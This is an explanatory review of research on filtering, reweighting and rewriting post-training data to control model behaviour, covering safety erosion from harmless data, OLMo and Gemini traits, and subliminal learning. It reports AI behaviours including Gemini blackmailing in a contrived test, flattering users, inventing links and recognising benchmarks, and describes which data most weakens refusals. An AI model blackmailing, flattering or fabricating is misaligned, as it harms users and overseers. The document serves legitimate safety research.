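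Bhalla and colleagues compared deletion with reward shaping, which changes the reward during training. If r is the reward for a reply and s measures how strongly the reply expresses an unwanted concept, training uses

r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues explain that deletion can only stop the data from teaching a behavior, while a large enough λ can teach the opposite. Swapping labels probably worked better than deletion in the earlier study for the same reason.

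*Predictive Data Debugging* presents deletion more favorably. In its example, a user who claims to be writing a thriller asks about a pistol illegally modified to be fully automatic. A model trained on the original pairs tries to help, while one trained on the cleaned dataset refuses. But one prompt is much weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

Deletion was less successful with a narrower behavior. Dolci contains fan-fiction requests in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The accepted replies describe the scene in detail, and DPO made the model more willing to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the pairs that matched a set of text patterns, but DPO still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, and suggest that the model had already learned the behavior from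 them. Other fan fiction among the preference pairs could then have strengthened it.

They tried to prevent three other behaviors that appear only with certain prompts: flattering users who ask pseudo-profound questions about physics, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links on sensitive subjects. On average, even the best method for each behavior only partly reduced it, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

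Formatting habits, such as bold text, tables and emoji, were easier to change. Bhalla and colleagues measured these by searching the model's answers for the relevant characters, so the results don't depend on a judge. Reward shaping and removing individual tokens from training brought the habits closest to their level before DPO, and worked more consistently than deleting whole pairs. But reducing one habit usually reduced the others too, probably because most of the methods detected elaborate formatting in general. By contrast, Rosser and Lee found that deleting whole documents from Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data had little effect on bold text or most of the other behaviors they tested.

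### Human-written conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tested their scores on OpenAssistant Conversations, a real dataset of more than 10,000 branching conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2 7B on the English part. They ranked the documents by how much each was expected to make the model "evil", kept different shares of the safest ones, and trained a model on each subset.

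| Training data | "Evil" score (0–100) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| All documents | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions in multi-turn conversations. The vector filter, the fastest of the activation-based scores, apparently kept all the improvement on this benchmark and avoided most of the increase in harm.

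This result is hard to attribute to the filter. Kowal and colleagues found that the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training data, and the filter kept only 5%. A model trained on a random 5% might therefore also have had a low score. It might have done well on MT-Bench too, because a base model can learn to hold a conversation from relatively few examples. Kowal and colleagues describe no comparison with a random subset or a content filter. Only 2% to 3% of the data was toxic, so a moderation classifier might have achieved a similar reduction by deleting far less.

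The differences are also small, with the unfiltered model and the best filtered one 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. If every answer scored either 0 or 100, researchers would need about 540 answers from each model for that gap to reach two standard errors. Less extreme scores would reduce that number, but variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The ranking of the methods is even less certain. Kowal and colleagues note that Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function were within each other's error bars when the methods kept only a small share of the data.

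### Harmless examples that weaken safety

The preference pairs that Goodfire deleted mostly contained recognizable harmful requests. But fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety, as mentioned earlier. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) examined which harmless examples weaken it the most.

They used keywords to remove anything explicitly harmful from two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and also removed examples of refusals. They then ranked the remaining examples by similarity to ten harmful exchanges about illegal activities. One ranking compared activations, and the other used the gradient score described earlier, which contrasts harmful replies with refusals. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat fully complied with harmful requests after training on 100 examples from each selection, averaged over five training runs.

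| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest by gradients | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model never fully complied. Training on 100 explicitly harmful exchanges raised the rate of full compliance to 65.8%, about as much as training on the worst harmless examples from Alpaca did. The Dolly results are less certain because the rate for the gradient-selected examples had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between training runs.

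The contrast with refusals was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly only by similarity to harmful exchanges, the model complied with 4.9% of requests after training on the highest-ranked examples and 47.9% after training on the lowest-ranked. The ranking was effectively reversed, so a developer who deleted the highest-ranked examples would have kept some of the most damaging ones.

Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the replies in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. Compliance after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the subject matter was the same. They suggest such examples change how the model begins its replies. A refusal depends heavily on its first few words, and a model that has learned to start with "1." may go on to answer the request.

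He and colleagues found that selection can reduce this side effect in math data. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised harmful compliance to 41.0%, while training on the 100 ranked safest by gradients raised it to 19.4%. The models solved 21.0% and 19.2% of the test problems, compared with 18.4% before training. Ranking by activations failed on the same dataset. The examples it ranked safest did more than twice as much damage as those it ranked most dangerous. The researchers concluded that gradients were more reliable than activations.

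#### Deleting the damaging examples

He et al. trained models on selected subsets but didn't test deleting the damaging examples and training on the rest. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did both. It also examined why harmless data weakens safety, and found that a fine-tuned model's activations still clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The largest change was in the model's general tendency to comply.

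DataShield measures this tendency with a probe that contrasts harmful answers to 100 harmful requests with refusals of the same requests, and scores each training example by projection difference. It estimates the activations on the model's own reply from those at the end of the prompt, which avoids generating a reply for every example.

Zhang and colleagues compared DataShield with Llama Guard 3, GradSafe, LARF (another activation-based score) and He and colleagues' gradient score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests. For each dataset, the first two columns show how often the model gave a harmful answer after training on the 1,000 highest- or lowest-ranked examples. The third shows this rate after training on 10,000 examples with the top 20% removed.

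| Method | Alpaca: highest | Alpaca: lowest | Alpaca: 20% deleted | Dolly: highest | Dolly: lowest | Dolly: 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.3% | 18.8% | not tested | 40.8% | 55.3% | not tested |
| GradSafe | 9.0% | 43.0% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 37.3% | 78.8% |
| Gradient score | 28.5% | 4.0% | 52.0% | 75.8% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| LARF | 38.3% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 82.8% | 5.5% | 50.3% |
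| DataShield | 47.0% | 0.8% | 32.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% | 47.0% |

Without any deletion, the model gave harmful answers to 61.8% of requests after training on Alpaca and 80.5% after training on Dolly. Deletion by DataShield score roughly halved the rate for Alpaca and lowered the rate for Dolly by two-fifths. The experiment had no random-removal baseline, but deletion by GradSafe score changed the rates by less than 4 percentage points, so removing a fifth of the data probably has little effect by itself. Even the best filtered models gave harmful answers far more often than the original model, which did so for 11.0% of requests.

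The two activation-based scores worked better than the gradient score, the opposite of what He and colleagues found. But the newer methods use activations more selectively. Both choose the layer that best reflects safety and contrast two kinds of example, while He and colleagues' activation ranking measured only similarity to harmful exchanges.

Zhang and colleagues left Llama Guard out of the deletion experiment, so the most useful comparison with a content filter is missing. The other columns suggest that filtering Dolly with Llama Guard would have worked badly for this model, because the examples it rated safest did more damage than those it rated least safe. But a moderation model can sometimes find damaging examples in harmless-looking data. After training on the Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least safe, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 82.5% of requests and Qwen2.5 7B to 80.0%,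 compared with 91.0% and 83.5% after training on the examples DataShield ranked highest. Llama Guard also graded the models' answers, which may have favored its own selections.

These rankings seem to transfer between models better than the influence scores for bad advice did. He and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat's activations to select Alpaca examples, then trained other models on them. Llama 3 8B fully complied with 57.0% of harmful requests after this training, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. A separate paper also called *DataShield* (2026) builds on this by combining signals from several models. It deletes the riskiest examples and masks risky passages in the rest, so developers can reuse the cleaned data for other models. The paper reports fewer harmful answers across a range of models, while preserving most of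 the benefit of fine-tuning. A shared weakness would explain the transfer, since training on lists and math problems could weaken refusals in any model whose refusals depend mainly on the first words of its response.

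## Behaviors that survive every kind of deletion

Deletion has worked best when researchers planted the harmful documents themselves or the behavior was narrow. Rosser and Lee tried it on ordinary behaviors that a chatbot learns in supervised fine-tuning, such as answering in bold type or telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Choosing the documents carefully generally worked no better than choosing them at random, and the main exception was refusal. Rosser and Lee had expected that removing the 5% or 10% of documents most responsible for a behavior would be enough to suppress it.

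### Seven habits of an assistant

Rosser and Lee started from the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint taken after midtraining and before any post-training. To keep repeated training affordable, they used LoRA with a rank of 64 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices) and trained on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's thinking model. Retraining still took more time and money than scoring the documents.

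They picked seven behaviors that were stronger after this fine-tuning than before it:

- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- validating the user's feelings
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers against a rubric. They then ranked all the documents by the four methods they had checked on risky financial advice: EK-FAC, a probe, an activation-shift score and a language-model judge. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of documents at random.

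When 10% of the training documents were deleted, no method significantly reduced any behavior except refusal, or did better than random deletion. Deleting 25% made little further difference. One longer test used the judge to delete more and more of the documents that presented both sides of a question. The behavior declined, but it declined just as fast when documents were deleted at random.

The most surprising result is that the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Each method deleted 2,500 documents, and only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, had contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". It would help to know how many of those 50 each method removed. The judge could have missed some because it was instructed to ignore each document's topic. A keyword filter for the phrase itself would have been a more direct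 test.

Deleting documents by probe score appeared to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but probably only because it spoiled the fine-tuning, since the retrained model also scored like the midtrained model on every other behavior. The same problem could affect the other comparisons, because a worse assistant will show fewer of an assistant's habits whichever documents are deleted. Only 49% of the answers from the model trained on all 25,000 documents were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for AI2's released model.

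The tests could also have missed modest effects. If each answer either showed a behavior or didn't, and about half did, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 7 percentage points with 100 answers each. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deletion didn't eliminate these habits, but weaker evidence that careful selection had no effect.

### Training on code alone

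Rosser and Lee next fine-tuned the midtrained model on only one kind of document, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviors still appeared. For example, a model fine-tuned only on programming exercises gave more liberal answers to political questions and presented both sides of an argument. This helps explain why deletion failed, since removing a quarter of the data still left thousands of programming exercises.

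Bold type, validating feelings and refusal were weaker in these models, and refusal didn't increase at all. When the researchers added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model began refusing again, and refusal rose above its level in the model trained on the full dataset without its top 10%. Refusal therefore seems to come from a limited set of recognizable documents, which is probably why deletion works on it.

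They also edited the training documents, stripping out the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type and make it easy to find. The share of answers containing bold didn't fall.

This result is less secure than the others. A reader of the post tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right data reduced bold in the model's answers. The reader understood the original test to have covered only the coding data, although the post describes removing every bold marker from the training data. The reader also found bold in 69% of the midtrained model's answers, while Rosser and Lee had reported 29%, rising to 96% after fine-tuning. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. Bhalla and colleagues changed formatting habits during preference training, which is another reason to doubt that bold is especially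 hard to remove.

### Taught thinly or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviors through a small contribution from every document. If 25,000 documents contribute equally, deleting any 10% removes 10% of the effect, and no ranking can do better than random deletion. Alternatively, the model may have already learned to play an assistant with these habits, and fine-tuning only elicits that character. Almost any set of chat examples would then be enough to elicit it.

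The result with coding problems fits either explanation. The replies might contain faint traces of all the other habits, or training on them might only teach the model that it is now an assistant.

Other evidence favors the idea that the model acquires a character before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's midtraining data include instruction-following examples, reasoning traces, and Tülu 3, an older post-training dataset from which AI2 adapted part of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. The midtrained model has therefore already been trained on many assistants' answers.

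The midtrained model can also produce some of the habits without fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with the word "Okay", a common opening in the reasoning traces it had read. This moved most of its scores towards those of the fine-tuned model and closed the gap for some behaviors. Gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the three behaviors that were also weaker after training on code.

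In another test, the researchers cut off answers from AI2's released model just before the behavior appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. For most behaviors, it continued much as the released model did. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had taught these two. The test somewhat favors the midtrained model, because the start of each answer also shows it what style to imitate.

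If midtraining created the character, deletion should work better on a model that skipped midtraining. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some of the experiments on a version of OLMo 3 that had only been pretrained. This model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and starting its answers with "Okay" didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the midtrained model had received, it could act as an assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors.

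Deletion was somewhat more effective on this model, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow set of documents also reproduced the behaviors less fully than it had in the midtrained model. Both results fit the second explanation. But deletion still did less than the researchers expected, so midtraining can't be the whole cause.

Neither explanation neatly fits the model's tendency to validate feelings. Fine-tuning seems to teach the behavior and few documents contain the phrase, yet deletion still failed to suppress it in the midtrained model. The two explanations may both apply in part, since sympathetic or cautious replies throughout the dataset could teach the model to be the kind of assistant that tells people their feelings are valid.

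### How far the result extends

One reader objected that the title of Rosser and Lee's post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, is mildly misleading. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining.

Evidence from pretraining is more favorable to filtering, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text. O'Brien et al. pretrained models with and without text about how an AI could subvert safety measures. Filtering out this text greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject while preserving their general knowledge of machine learning. A model can't easily work out such facts from unrelated documents, but it can pick up a tone or a political leaning almost anywhere in its training data.

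The result may not extend to all post-training either. Rosser and Lee used LoRA and a small sample of the data, and most of the behaviors they studied were broad. Goodfire had more success with a much narrower behavior.

### Changing who writes the replies

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports the same problem. It compared two Gemini models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions, and the scores were very similar on a range of safety tests. Filtering the fine-tuning data worked badly, even though these results suggested it was a good place to remove unwanted traits.

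Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) examines three such behaviors. The fine-tuned Gemini expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when asked to summarize recent documents, and blackmails someone in a contrived test scenario.

Language models, called teachers, wrote the replies in the fine-tuning data. To test the teacher's effect, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on replies from different teachers. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original replies, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The trained model's scores also tended to follow the teacher's when the teacher was Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

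The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most to each trait. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either reply involved roleplay. The table shows what happened to each trait when they treated its prompts differently from the rest.

| Chosen prompts (5% to 7%) | All other prompts | Trait after training |
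|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | Olmo's replies | present |
| Olmo's replies | Gemini's replies | absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's replies | present |

Changing the replies to the chosen prompts could add or remove the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that related behavior "leaks in" to fill the gap. In this explanation, a model with no document showing how to react to a date falls back on what it learned from the other replies, all of which Gemini wrote. Olmo's replies give the model a different example to follow.

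The company couldn't determine whether the trait persists after filtering because the model infers a general character or because every filter missed milder versions of the trait. Either way, the problem is redundancy, because removing a few documents has no effect if any large enough part of the dataset can produce the behavior.

The three traits also responded differently to changes in the training data, so a single "Gemini character" is unlikely to explain them all. Date confusion rose steadily as the researchers randomly replaced more of Olmo's replies with Gemini's. Blackmail appeared with fewer of Gemini's replies, and it increased when they used Gemini's replies for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. Distress fell when they switched to Olmo's prompts, whichever model wrote the replies.

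### Traits in unrelated data

In an extreme version of the first explanation, a document can teach a trait without containing any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and then had it write number sequences. After fine-tuning on those sequences, a student model named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

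Gisler and colleagues tested whether this happens in ordinary prose. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A language-model judge rejected any paraphrase that didn't closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy chose the animal more often than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The effect was only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls.

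The effect on dolphins was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. A content filter for affection towards dolphins would delete none of these sentences. Research on poisoned training data has also found that planted effects can survive filtering.

It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in open models it depends heavily on the LoRA rank and vanishes when training adjusts all the parameters. It also depends on context, such as the system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At a rank of 32, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals when given the same system prompt, but in only 13% when given an empty one.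 Before fine-tuning, the rate was 9%. However, the strongest results in the original study came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in every task tested, including eight new ones.

Subliminal learning in this strict sense probably doesn't explain why deletion failed on OLMo or Gemini. The evidence for it comes mostly from teachers and students that are copies of the same model, and results for other pairs are mixed. OLMo's replies came from QwQ and DeepSeek, and Google DeepMind's teacher and student were also different models. The Gemini student also didn't simply copy its teacher, since it blackmailed more often and was confused about dates less often.

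Even an invisible signal can sometimes be removed. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the tokens on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions, and eliminated it by excluding those tokens from training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also presents a method that finds and blocks such transfer without harming performance on the task. Comparing how models respond to documents may therefore reveal signals that can't be found by reading the documents for their meaning.

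### Rewriting the same examples

Deletion could fail because the methods choose the wrong documents, or because removing even the right ones does little. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting the replies in influential examples works better than deleting the examples or doubling their weight. Because they made every change to the same examples, this result helps separate the two explanations.

The researchers trained four models on the same 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 dataset, in the same order. They computed EK-FAC scores using 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, then selected the 1,600 examples that most promoted declining and the 1,600 that most discouraged it. They rewrote replies as one of 80 stock refusals or, to discourage declining, as a stock phrase that agreed to help without answering the question.

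The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after training with refusals as replies.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Promoting examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

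The models also refused more questions they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 77% to 68% when the researchers rewrote the discouraging examples, and to 73% when they rewrote random ones.

Rewriting the promoting examples often produced a large early increase in refusals that then faded. Rewriting the discouraging ones worked more slowly, and its effect was often still growing late in training. The effects of deletion fluctuated above and below the baseline, so measuring them at a single point in training could have suggested success or failure by chance. The effect of rewriting grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. Deletion showed no such pattern, and deleting more examples sometimes moved the behavior further in the wrong direction.

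The researchers found a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. With the original data, the model scored 0.84 on the HarmBench safety test (higher is safer). Deleting the examples that most promoted refusal lowered this only to 0.83, and deleting those that most discouraged refusal gave the same score. Replacing the replies in the refusal-promoting examples with agreement lowered it to 0.42.

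#### Is deletion or selection to blame?

Rewriting the examples selected by influence score mostly worked better than rewriting random ones, so the scores contain useful information. On OLMo 2 1B, Luo and colleagues also got larger and longer-lasting effects with EK-FAC than with the alternatives, including a probe and gradient similarity.

But a good example to rewrite isn't necessarily a good one to delete. Rewriting requires a relevant prompt, such as a question with no known answer, so that a new reply will teach the model something, while deletion requires an existing reply that causes the behavior. Many of the examples at both ends of the ranking involved unanswerable questions, and choosing examples by the absolute value of their score worked nearly as well for rewriting. The scores may therefore identify relevant prompts well but predict the effects of the original replies poorly.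 If so, deletion also failed partly because the wrong examples were selected.

Selection mattered less in one of the safety tests. When the researchers replaced replies with agreement, the score on harmful WildJailbreak requests fell from 0.79 to 0.33 for the promoting examples, 0.47 for the discouraging ones and 0.35 for random ones. Adding 1,600 replies that agree to anything can apparently badly weaken a model's refusals, almost regardless of which examples are changed.

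Google DeepMind's experiment is clearer evidence against deletion itself, because its researchers chose prompts by a simple property of the replies, without any attribution score. They found that changing those replies could remove the trait but deleting them could not. Goodfire also got a larger reduction from swapping the labels on its preference pairs than from deleting the pairs.

Rewriting requires a developer to know what the better reply would be, and Luo and colleagues consider the method most natural for behaviors with a clear opposite, such as refusing and complying. It can fail even when the opposite is obvious. In Rosser and Lee's test, OLMo still answered in bold after its training data was rewritten to remove the bold markers.
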